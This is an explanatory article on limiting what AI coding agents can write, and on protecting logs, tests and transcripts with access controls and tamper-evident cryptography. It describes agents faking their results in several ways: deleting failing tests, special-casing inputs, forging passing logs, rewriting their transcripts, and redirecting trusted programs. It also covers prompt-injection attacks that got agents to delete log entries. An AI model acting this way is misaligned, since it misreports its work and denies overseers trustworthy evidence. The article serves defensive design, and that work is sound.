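# Restricting what an AI agent can write as a safety mechanism

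## What an agent can write, and what its evidence is worth

Write restriction is a security measure in which whoever deploys an AI agent decides which files, logs, tests and settings it may create, change or delete, and blocks all other writes. This is meant to limit damage, since an agent without write access to a customer database cannot wipe it. It is also meant to keep evidence reliable. People judge an agent's work largely by what the agent leaves behind (code, test results, logs, a closing summary), and an agent that can edit those things can make bad work look good. Without that access, a claim of success would be based on records that the agent could not have forged.

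The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an international statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing them. Two of these are least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what the agent did. Together they raise the practical question of who should be allowed to write the audit trail.

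### The agent, the harness and state

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as edit files, run commands or call services. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else in a loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, any stored memory and the user's request. The model replies with an answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit.

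The harness usually also records what happened, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this role. If a dispute arises later, that record may be the only evidence an auditor has.

State is anything that persists after an action and can affect later events, such as files, databases, logs, settings and memory notes. Write permission is the authority to create, change or delete it. Pirch and colleagues divide state into persistent state (the agent's identity files, credentials and permissions) and ephemeral state (the task queue, session history, tool outputs and log files), which a system can delete once a task is over. Most of what an auditor would want is ephemeral state, which is among the things the software needs least to keep running.

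Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a billing function that rounds some invoices wrongly, causing one test in the repository to fail. The agent must be able to write source code to do the job. Depending on the set-up, it may also be able to write the tests, the log of the test run, the transcript of its own session and the final report. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, built a similar set-up to study cheating by coding agents. It required a report and test logs, and it kept a transcript in a hidden folder that the agent could edit.

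| Item | Who writes it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The agent | Customers; anyone who reviews the change |
| Tests | The company's developers, and the agent if the files are open to it | The program that scores the work; the agent, as a guide to the bug |
| Test log | The agent, when it saves the output of a command | A reviewer who does not rerun the tests |
| Session transcript | The harness, and the agent if the file sits on a machine where it can write | An auditor, or an AI model that acts as judge |
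| Final report | The agent | The manager who accepts or rejects the fix |

An agent may be able to write to its own transcript, although people tend to think of the transcript as the system's record and not the agent's. Where the file is stored matters as much as who normally writes it. Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, continuously saves its sessions to local transcript files, according to Anthropic, its developer. The files are unencrypted, and Anthropic's *claude directory* documentation lists the operating system's file permissions as their only protection. An agent that runs commands under the user's account will normally have the user's rights over these files, unless a sandbox or some other rule removes those rights.

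### What a passing report is worth

In the theory of evidence, the usual way to decide how much the manager should believe a report that the tests pass is to compare how likely the report is if the fix is real with how likely it is if the fix has failed. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes this ratio as the means by which evidence distinguishes between two competing hypotheses. Multiplying the odds of success before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it.

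Take some round figures for illustration. Before reading anything, the manager gives the agent a 50% chance of having fixed the bug. A real fix leads to a passing report 95% of the time; in the remaining 5% something unrelated breaks. Write *f* for the false-pass rate, the chance of a passing report when the bug is still there. Then

P(fixed | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + *f* × 0.5) = 0.95 / (0.95 + *f*)

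If *f* is 2%, the likelihood ratio is 47.5 and a pass raises the probability of success from 50% to about 98%. Out of 200 such jobs, the 100 successes yield 95 passing reports and the 100 failures yield only 2. If the agent forges its results so often that *f* rises to 90%, the failures yield 90 passing reports and the ratio drops to 1.06. A pass then raises the probability only to about 51%, so the manager learns almost nothing from it.

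Even that second report counts as support under the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood. As *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases the law, data favour one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds 1. Hacking later objected that the same ratio can represent different strengths of evidence in different applications, which is a reason not to read 47.5 on a universal scale. The objection matters less when comparing two ratios on the same job, with the same pair of hypotheses.

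The probability that a fix is correct after it passes also depends on how often the agent fixes bugs of that difficulty. For a hard bug that the agent fixes one time in ten, a pass at *f* = 2% raises the probability only to 84%.

The chance *f* that a wrong fix passes has two sources. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong fix passes an honest run of the tests, because the tests are weak or the agent wrote code to suit them. Let *g* be the chance that the agent forges a pass when the honest run would have failed. Then *f* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *g*. If *a* is 2%, an agent that forges a pass for just one in ten failures raises *f* to about 12%, and the chance that a passing fix is correct falls from 98% to 89%.

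A write restriction is useful when it keeps *f* low, and it does so through *g*. It does little about *a*. An agent that special-cases writes code that gives the answer a known test expects instead of solving the problem. To do this, it needs write access only to the source code, which it has to edit anyway. The test run and the log are both genuine. All 55 unscripted cheats in Ghosh's main study worked this way.

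A restriction can also get in the way of honest work, for example by stopping the agent from correcting a test that is wrong. Suppose this cuts the chance of a pass after a real fix from 95% to 60%. With *f* at 2%, a pass still means about a 97% chance that the fix is real. More good fixes fail the check, but the company can trust the fixes that pass almost as much as before.

### The same forgery fools some readers and not others

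*f* depends as much on what the reader looks at as on the agent. Ghosh showed this with eight scripted agents, two honest and six dishonest, with no AI model making the decisions. Each worked on the same task in the same sandbox, and simple keyword programs stood in for AI judges. The table covers the six dishonest scripts.

| What the script did | Tests run on the files it left | Its own claim of success | Judge of report, logs and code changes | Judge of the transcript it could edit |
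|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success after a failing run | Caught | Fooled | Fooled | Caught |
| Deleted the failing check and reran the tests | Fooled | Fooled | Caught | Caught |
| Special-cased the failing input | Fooled | Fooled | Caught | Caught |
| Wrote a passing log without running the tests | Caught | Fooled | Fooled | Caught |
| Read a forbidden password file and sent it out | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | Caught |
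| Did the same, then rewrote its transcript | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled |

A judge with the harness's own copy of the transcript, which the agent could not reach, caught all six. So did a program that read a cryptographically signed log of the tool calls, so the signature did not improve detection in this demonstration. It did make later tampering detectable. When Ghosh removed the incriminating entries from the signed log, verification failed, whereas anyone with access to the harness's plain copy could have edited it unnoticed. Because the demonstration used scripts, it shows only that a forgery can work, not how often real models try one. Ghosh's advice against scoring agents on artefacts they control still applies to any agent with write access to its own evidence.

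### Four security terms

The proposals for protecting records use four security terms defined in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): *cryptographic hash function*, *message authentication code (MAC)*, *digital signature* and *trusted computing base (TCB)*.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, or a file that produces a chosen hash. If the company stores the hash of its test file where the agent cannot write, any later edit to the tests will produce a mismatch. An agent that can also replace the stored hash can hide its edits.

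A message authentication code is a checksum computed with a secret key that the writer and the checker share. An agent without the key cannot compute a valid code for a log entry it has altered. Both the writer and the checker can compute the code, so the code cannot prove to an outsider which of them wrote the entry.

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. As long as no one else has the private key, the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

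The trusted base is everything that must work correctly, and stay out of the agent's control, for a guarantee to hold. NIST's definition includes hardware, firmware and software. For the billing bug, it might consist of the operating system, the software that confines the agent, the program that reruns the tests and whatever holds the signing key.

Cryptography can establish that nobody has changed a record since its author sealed it, but the record's value as evidence still depends on the author's honesty. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before, to the coding harness aider and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

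### Five adversaries

What a restriction achieves depends on whom it has to stop. Five adversaries cover the range, from the least dangerous to the most.

The *erring agent* is trying to do the job but makes mistakes. It might overwrite a log, or write "all tests pass" in the report before running the tests. Ghosh saw the second mistake in 5 of 40 runs, and the agent corrected the report each time.

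The *shortcut-taker* does whatever makes the check pass with the least effort. If deleting a failing test is easier than repairing the rounding function, it deletes the test, but it doesn't plan how to hide the deletion. Without that option, it may do the work properly or try the next easiest shortcut.

The *sandboxed deceiver* does plan. It runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach. Within those limits, it will forge logs, rewrite its transcript and present a special case as a real fix, but it cannot reach the host machine, the signing keys or any tests stored outside. Ghosh's threat model sets the same boundaries without assuming hostile intent. Pirch and colleagues similarly treat the model as wholly untrusted, because an attacker can manipulate it into producing almost any output, and ask that the system stay secure whatever the model outputs.

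The *host-level adversary* controls the machine on which the harness runs, either because the agent has broken out of its sandbox or because somebody has tampered with the software. Dai and colleagues built a limited version by inserting a small program that changed failing test output to passing output before it reached the model or the record, so both received the same false result. A separate log of the machine's processes had kept the tests' real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An adversary with full control of the host could have falsified that log too.

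A *colluding operator* runs the system, wants the record to be false, and holds the keys that protect it. According to Dai and colleagues, only a copy held by someone else can serve as evidence against an operator who rewrites the logs. In one set of runs, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log byte for byte. These copies cover what passed between the harness and the model, but not what the agent's commands did on the operator's machines.

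### Five views of the remedy

Opinions differ on which safeguard to prioritise. Some people would never give the agent write access to the tests or the log. Others favour tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change to a record. A third group would hand the record and its keys to a program or organisation separate from the agent and its harness. A fourth would change the agent's incentives, penalising it less for honestly reporting failure than for faking success. A fifth would rely on the agent's account as little as possible and test the delivered work directly.

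Most of these measures combine easily, and Ghosh's system used nearly all of them. The agent worked in a container with no network access and read-only system files. A signer outside the container signed every tool call, and hidden tests ran on a copy of the work taken after the container had stopped. In some runs, the instructions also included a sentence discouraging cheating. All of this depended on the host machine and on the signing keys never leaving it, which Ghosh acknowledges outsiders must take on trust.

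## Keeping evidence out of the agent's reach with permissions

An agent cannot forge a record that it doesn't have permission to write, provided the software enforcing the restriction works. This is the strongest argument for prevention, and it applies however clever the agent is. Nobody has to guess the agent's motives or recognise a forgery. In the billing example, a working restriction eliminates forged passes and leaves only the wrong fixes that pass a real run of the tests.

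A more capable agent may still be better at finding flaws in the enforcement. The focus therefore shifts from the agent's character, which is hard to test, to ordinary software that people can inspect. Computer security researchers have worked on such software for more than fifty years.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel advising the US Air Force on how one computer could safely serve people with different security clearances. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried more about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs to take over the system from within. A coding agent has much the same opportunities as this user.

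The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the user running that program may do. The permissions form a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists what that subject may do with that object, such as read it or write to it.

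Anderson required the hardware and software that do the checking to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The checks are worthless if a program can alter them. If the system suspends them for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements. The mechanism must be small because a large one might be sound without anyone being able to establish that it is.

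The hardware of a Honeywell computer of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. That made the operating system part of the security mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Teams hired to break into the system had repeatedly succeeded.

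The panel did not think such attack exercises could ever show that a system was secure. If one team fails to break in, a better team might still succeed. Similarly, a company that watches an agent fail to reach its log in a thousand runs has learned something only about that agent in those runs. An analysis of the mechanism would also apply to later agents.

The reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, physical protection of the machine, secure communications and working hardware. A backdoor in the underlying software would also defeat it, so the panel wanted trusted people to write the security functions in a secure environment. A company that lets a coding agent maintain its own sandbox is not taking that precaution.

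### Access lists and capabilities

An operating system can store the access matrix by column or by row. A column is an access control list, which belongs to a file and lists the users who may read or write it. A row belongs to a program and lists its capabilities. A capability here means an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants specific rights over it, not a model's skill. Designers of shared computers were using the term by the mid-1960s. One of their capabilities might point to a block of memory and specify whether a computation could read, write or execute it.

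*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capability systems are not equivalent, because the access matrix is a snapshot that leaves out how rights change over time. Many people had concluded that they were equivalent because the matrix's rows and columns hold the same information. The systems also differ in practice in what they treat as a subject. An access list needs a stable set of names, so it usually names user accounts, and every program a person starts receives all of that person's rights. A capability system can treat each running program as a separate subject, so a coding agent need not inherit its developer's right to edit the tests.

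Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. On a Unix system, a program asks to open a file by name, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. In the kind of capability system they favour, a program can refer to a file only by using a token that grants access to it. An agent with a token for the source folder but none for the log cannot even ask to change the log.

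One old objection to capability systems was that programs could pass their tokens to anyone. Miller and colleagues answer it by examining an attack from 1984. A program with low clearance writes its own token into a low-clearance file, which a program with high clearance can read. The second program then uses the token to copy secrets into that file. The attack works only if tokens are ordinary data. Most capability systems keep tokens separate from data, and a program can pass one only to another program it already has a token to contact.

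Many agents hold credentials of the weaker kind, such as API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses as a password for an online service, so an agent that can read the key can copy it into a file, a message or its own notes.

The owner of a resource can also take access back if it hands out indirect tokens. Suppose the harness needs to stop all edits before testing begins. It gives the agent a token for a small forwarding program, which passes each write on to the source folder and which only the harness can turn off. When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness turns the forwarder off. The agent still has its token, but that token and any copies it gave to helpers no longer work.

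### The confused deputy

An agent that cannot write to a file may be able to get another program to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory named SYSX. It gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX so that the compiler could save usage statistics there. The company's billing file was also in SYSX.

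Users could have the compiler write debugging output to a file they named. One user named the billing file. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy went through the obvious repairs and found problems with each. The compiler could have refused all names in SYSX, but somebody might have had a legitimate reason to save output there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the compiler would have needed an update whenever another was added. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications needed more than two sources of authority. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down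 had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Capabilities keep the two separate. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. The compiler uses that token to write the debugging output and its own token to write the statistics. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no token for it, and so can't give the compiler one.

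Anderson (1972) described part of this problem in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, noting that on most systems a service routine could not identify the program that had called it and so could not check whether the request was valid. The study's panel wanted operating-system code to have only the user's rights whenever it was working for that user.

The billing agent could exploit a test program in the same way. Suppose the test program has permission to write to the official log and accepts a file name for an optional extra report. The agent has no access to the log, so it gives the log's name as the file name for the report. The test program then overwrites the record of the failed run, although the agent itself never wrote to a forbidden file.

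### Two models of integrity

Military rules on data were largely about secrecy, but integrity, meaning protection against improper changes, needs different rules. It may be harmless to let anyone read a database of interstate roads, yet logistics planners may depend on it in a national emergency. Like many test suites, it should be open for everyone to read, with very few people allowed to change it.

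The Biba model, from the 1970s, gives every program and file an integrity level. In its best-known version, a program may write only to files at or below its own level and may read only files at or above it. The write rule stops an agent from editing a log with a higher level than its own, and the read rule keeps a trusted program from acting on material the agent may have contaminated.

A more flexible version, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to match what it has read. Write il(*s*) for the integrity level of a program *s*, and il(*o*) for the level of a file *o*. After *s* reads *o*, its new level is

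il′(*s*) = min(il(*s*), il(*o*))

The program may then write only to files whose level is no higher than its own, so information can never move to a higher level. Suppose one program copies material from a first file to a second, and another copies it from the second to a third. Before writing, each program drops to the level of the file it read or lower, so the third file cannot have a higher level than the first. The same is true of a chain of any length.

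This can stop an agent from doing its task. If it starts at the level of the source code and then reads a web page with a lower level, it can't edit the code it is supposed to fix until a restart restores its level. The stricter version avoids this by forbidding the agent to read the page, but the page may contain information the agent needs.

Biba's levels also treat all changes to a file alike, so they cannot express a rule that the agent's test results may go into the log only through an approved program. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a policy for commercial needs such as this. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises the policy's three elements as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

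In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change protected data only by running procedures certified to leave the data in a valid state, such as a bookkeeping program that enters each payment in two accounts. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Each procedure must write enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct the operation.

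For the billing fix, the agent can request a test run but cannot write the result. A certified procedure runs the tests and adds the outcome to the log. The agent cannot change the procedure or approve its own fix. These limits depend on careful certification. If the procedure copies the agent's summary into the log, the system can still record a false pass without any access rule being broken.

### What a proof of enforcement covers

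In 1972, a mechanism small enough to check completely was only a goal. In 2011, researchers completed a computer-checked proof of integrity for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that uses capabilities. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory and devices. The proof shows that a program running on seL4 can change only what the access policy allows and cannot acquire more authority than the policy permits. An earlier proof had shown that the kernel's C code matches its specification, so the integrity result applies to the code as well as the design.

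Given a suitable policy, no sequence of requests to the kernel will let an agent make a write that the policy forbids, however capable the agent is. This theorem assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and the kernel's hand-written assembly code work correctly, and that no device bypasses the kernel and writes directly to memory.

The proof does not cover whether the policy itself is safe. If the policy lets a test program write to the log and lets the agent choose the test program's output file, the agent can use the test program to overwrite the log, as in the Tymshare case, even on a verified kernel. Most coding agents also run on general-purpose systems such as Linux, whose kernels contain millions of lines of code and have no comparable proof.

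### Protecting an agent from hostile text

Language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text, so an agent may follow a command that an attacker has placed in an email or web page. This attack, called prompt injection, turns the agent into a confused deputy that uses its user's authority on the attacker's behalf.

Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL to limit the damage. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. The system handles the request as follows:

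1. A planner, which is a language model, reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: fetch the latest email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The planner never sees the text.
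4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted as well.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing email. If the address is one that the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Willison had proposed the division between two models in 2023. With that division alone, a malicious email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the planner's program would then send the message there. CaMeL's labels and policy check deal with this case. The labels describe where data came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call them capabilities, but they don't grant access as the tokens in Hardy's solution do.

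The final decision does not depend on a model recognising an attack. Willison sees this as the main attraction, because an attacker can keep searching for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective detector misses. CaMeL's designers still do not regard prompt injection as solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and people who receive too many approval requests tend to start approving everything.

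CaMeL is meant to protect an honest planner from hostile input, and it offers much less protection against a deceptive planner. Suppose the planner for the billing fix writes a program that puts "all tests pass" in the log. Those words come from the planner, so no label marks them as untrusted. The interpreter will block the write only if it has a rule against writing to the log. With such a rule, it acts as a reference monitor, and the data labels make no difference.

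### Checking the agent's program before it runs

A programming language can also enforce restrictions on the planner. *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write code instead of calling tools directly. They write it in Scala 3, with a feature called capture checking. Capabilities are variables in the program, and each one controls access to a resource or an effect. The compiler tracks which capabilities each part of the program can use before the program runs.

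For the billing fix, the harness could supply a variable that allows writes to the source folder but none that allows writes to the log. The compiler would then reject any program from the agent that tried to change the log, whatever the model's reason for writing it. The restriction would therefore apply to a deceptive planner as well as to one misled by hostile text.

The compiler can also enforce what Odersky and colleagues call local purity, meaning that a chosen part of the program has no side effects. An agent can use such a part to process classified data without being able to send it elsewhere. In their experiments, agents wrote code under these rules with no significant loss in task performance, and the compiler reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects.

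This protection works only while the agent can't bypass the language. Coding agents usually need to run shell commands, which are text commands for starting programs and managing files. A variable that gives an agent access to an ordinary shell lets it do everything the shell can do, including running programs that the Scala compiler has never checked. The operating system then has to impose the limits.

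### Agents compared with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues apply operating-system security to the agent as a whole. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and tools to system calls, which are the defined requests that programs make to the kernel.

A kernel runs with privileges that its users lack, but the agents studied had no such separation. File access checks ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming messages, so a successful attack on one could affect the other. Some security rules were only instructions in the model's prompt, which later text could override. By Anderson's standard, such a rule is neither tamper-proof nor always invoked.

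The comparison also shows a less obvious way to fake a test result. Operating systems look for programs in a list of folders. An add-on that can edit this list, or overwrite a helper script, can make a different program run in place of a trusted tool. In the billing example, the agent could make its own program run instead of the test program without changing any test files.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four general-purpose agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. In one attack, the attacker gave the agent a secret, which ended up in the session log, and then sent a chat message asking the agent to delete it from the log. This worked on every agent except Nanobot, which the researchers ran with its optional sandbox switched on.

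A sandbox did not always protect the evidence. NemoClaw, which runs its agent in a container, blocked attempts to rewrite the agent's code and configuration, but let the agent delete entries from the session log and empty its security audit log.

All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw when it ran an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, a more capable model, without reworking the prompts, only 5 succeeded, including both attacks on logs. A request to delete a log entry may look like routine housekeeping, so even a well-behaved model has little reason to refuse it.

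Pirch and colleagues recommend giving only the harness write access to the logs and making the storage append-only or tamper-evident. On Linux, an administrator can mark a file as append-only, so that ordinary programs with write access can add to it but cannot change or delete earlier entries. This setting is useful only if the agent lacks full administrator rights, which would let it remove the mark.

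### Permissions for the billing fix

Before the company draws up an access matrix for its coding agent, it has to account for how tests run. A test program often loads the code it is testing into its own process, where that code runs with the test program's rights. If the test program can write to the log, a line hidden in the billing function can too. That line could also stop the process before the tests finish and report success to whatever program started it.

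The arrangement below separates the agent's code from the record-keeper, the program that writes the records and holds the keys that protect them. The record-keeper runs outside the sandbox. It reads the tests and sends invoice data to the agent's code, which runs in a separate process. It then compares the code's answers with the expected ones and writes the result to the log.

| Item | Agent | Agent's code during tests | Record-keeper | Company staff |
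|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing source code | Read and write until it submits the fix | Read | Read | Read and write |
| Existing tests and expected answers | Read | None | Read | Read and write |
| Proposed changes to tests | Read and write | None | None | Read; accept or reject |
| Test program and its settings | Read | None | Read and run | Read and write |
| Official test log | Read | None | Append | Read |
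| Session transcript | None | None | Append | Read |
| Final report | Read and write until it submits the fix | None | Read | Read |
| Harness, permission rules and program search list | None | None | Read | Administrator can write |
| Signing keys | None | None | Use | Administrator can replace |
| Scratch folder | Read and write | None | None | Read and delete |

The agent can read the existing tests because they help it find the rounding error. Seeing the tests also makes it easier for the agent to special-case the expected answers, and file permissions cannot prevent that. If the agent thinks a test is wrong, it can propose a correction for a developer to accept or reject. The official run uses the old test until a developer accepts the correction.

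Test settings need the same protection as the tests. Many test programs read a configuration file that determines which tests to run, and developers often keep it next to the source code. An agent with write access to the whole project folder can switch off a failing test without opening the test file. The restriction has to cover every file that can change the outcome of the official run.

The agent may run any tests in its own sandbox while it works, but these don't count as official results. When the agent submits the fix, the harness removes the agent's write access to the source code, and the record-keeper tests an unchangeable copy. Otherwise, the agent could submit one version for testing and deliver another.

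"Append" in the table means access to a record-keeper, a service that only accepts new entries and doesn't let the caller choose a file name, so nobody can use it the way Tymshare's user used the compiler. The record-keeper also assigns each entry's time and run number itself, so a request from the agent cannot make a new result look like an old one.

In practice, the staff column needs to be divided further. By Clark and Wilson's reasoning, the developer who approves the fix should not also be the administrator who can change the permission rules. No one in the column can edit the log through their normal account, although an administrator with full control of the machine could get around that. The agent still writes the final report, so the manager should treat it as a guide to the change and check the result in the official log.

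## Making changes visible with append-only and tamper-evident logs

Permissions protect a log only until somebody gets around them. The agent may find a flaw in the sandbox, or an administrator may grant too much access. NemoClaw's sandbox, for instance, let the agent empty its audit log. With an ordinary text log, one such lapse puts the whole history in doubt, including entries from months earlier and any that recorded the break-in. With a tamper-evident log, an intruder may still be able to change old entries, but anyone who checks the log afterwards will detect the change.

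For judging an agent's work, detection can be nearly as good as prevention. If the company rejects every fix whose log fails the check, a forged pass in an altered log never counts, and the false-pass rate stays low. The company also has to reject fixes with missing logs, or the agent could delete the evidence. The trusted base can also be small. To check old entries, an auditor needs a sound hash function and a short value, typically 32 bytes, from somewhere the agent can't write. Nobody has to show that millions of lines of operating-system code are free of flaws.

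In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) considered insiders who could take over the logging system itself. They thought it might be impossible to prevent such people from tampering, so they asked for a strong guarantee that tampering would be detected. But detection comes after the event, so it does not restore a customer database that the agent has already wiped.

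### The hash chain

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of whole agent sessions, traces the basic technique to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Each entry gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The last hash in the chain is the head. A short log for the billing fix might look like this:

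| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent submits its fix | h(1) = H(h(0), entry 1) |
| 2 | Official test run: 41 passed, 1 failed | h(2) = H(h(1), entry 2) |
| 3 | Agent submits its final report | h(3) = H(h(2), entry 3) |
| 4 | Job closed | h(4) = H(h(3), entry 4), the head |

Suppose the agent gains write access and changes entry 2 to "42 passed". A checker who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets a value that differs from the stored h(2). The agent can replace h(2) with the new value, but the stored h(3) was calculated from the old one, so entry 3 fails the check. If the agent corrects h(3), entry 4 fails.

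An agent that can replace h(2), h(3) and h(4) ends up with a valid chain and a false test result. Recomputing them takes three hash calculations, and an ordinary computer could recompute a million in seconds. A hash chain alone therefore protects only against someone who can change part of the log but not the rest.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine and keeps a chain of this kind. Its checker reports the first break and whether the cause is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or an altered entry. If a privileged user rewrites the whole table, it will still pass the check unless someone has kept a copy of the chain's head elsewhere.

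### Publishing the head

The repair no longer works if a copy of h(4) is kept out of the agent's reach. The agent would need a false entry 2 that still produced the original head, and it cannot feasibly find one. The company could send the head to an auditor or, as Crosby and Wallach suggest for a time-stamping service, print it in a newspaper. It could also record the head on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and check.

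The more often the record-keeper publishes the head, the fewer existing entries an intruder can rewrite unnoticed. If the record-keeper adds *r* entries per second and publishes the head every *T* seconds, an intruder who takes over just before a publication can rewrite everything since the last one, at most *r* × *T* entries. Older entries have to match a head that is already public. At one entry per second and one publication every 100 seconds, at most 100 existing entries are at risk.

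Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, estimated what this costs on a blockchain. They published 100 heads on a test network, measured the computation each one used, and projected the fees for a log of 100,000 events at one event per second:

| Events between publications | Longest stretch at risk | Cost on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
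|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures vary a lot with fees and exchange rates, but whatever those are, cutting the exposed stretch to a tenth takes ten times as many publications and so costs ten times as much.

An operator who wants more time to rewrite the log can also publish the head late, so someone outside has to know the schedule and notice a missed publication. A published head also cannot restore lost entries. If the original entry 2 is gone, the head shows that somebody changed the log but not that a test had failed. The company therefore needs a second copy of the entries.

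### Keys that protect the past

Hashes alone do not protect entries written since the last hash was published. Adding a message authentication code to each entry does not protect them from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. The machine has to hold the secret key, so the intruder can steal it and authenticate false versions of old entries.

In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property called forward integrity, under which an intruder who steals the current key can't forge log entries from before the theft. Their *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) shows how to use generators of random-looking keys to build authentication codes with this kind of protection.

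Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked out a cheap version for logs. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first secret key, A(1). For each entry *i*, the logging machine does the following:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain, which gives h(*i*).
2. It uses the key A(*i*) to compute an authentication code for h(*i*), and stores the code with the entry.
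3. It hashes A(*i*) to get the next key, A(*i* + 1).
4. It erases A(*i*).

An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds only the key A(101). Hash functions can't feasibly be run backwards, so the intruder cannot recover A(100) or any earlier key. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot write valid replacements. The trusted machine still has A(1), so it can calculate every later key and check the whole log. The scheme is vulnerable only if an intruder arrives before step 4 is complete and obtains the key for the entry in progress.

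The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), offers the same guarantee for entries logged before the takeover, but none for later ones, because an intruder in control of the machine has the current key and can log anything. Suppose the billing agent breaks out of its sandbox at 14:00 and takes over the record-keeper. The entry for a failed test run at 13:50 is still safe from forgery, but an entry for a "passing" run at 14:05 is worthless as evidence, even though its code is valid. An auditor therefore has to know roughly when the takeover happened, which the log may not show.

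The scheme also assumes that the machine erases its old keys. Many companies take regular snapshots of their virtual machines, and a snapshot containing A(50) would let an intruder forge entry 50 and every later entry. The trusted machine holds the first key, so it could forge the entire log. This matters more when a customer is suing the company than when the company is checking its own agent.

According to its *Forward Secure Sealing* documentation, the security-focused operating platform Ghaf seals its logs at set intervals instead of after every entry, and changes the key over time. An administrator can shorten the interval so that fewer entries are waiting to be sealed.

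Schneier and Kelsey saw their scheme as a compromise for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. If a machine might be taken over every minute, they wanted it to send its entries to a trusted machine at least that often. With a fast, reliable and permanent connection, it could send each entry immediately, and there would be no need to protect old entries on a captured machine. Coding agents in data centres usually have such a connection.

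### Merkle trees

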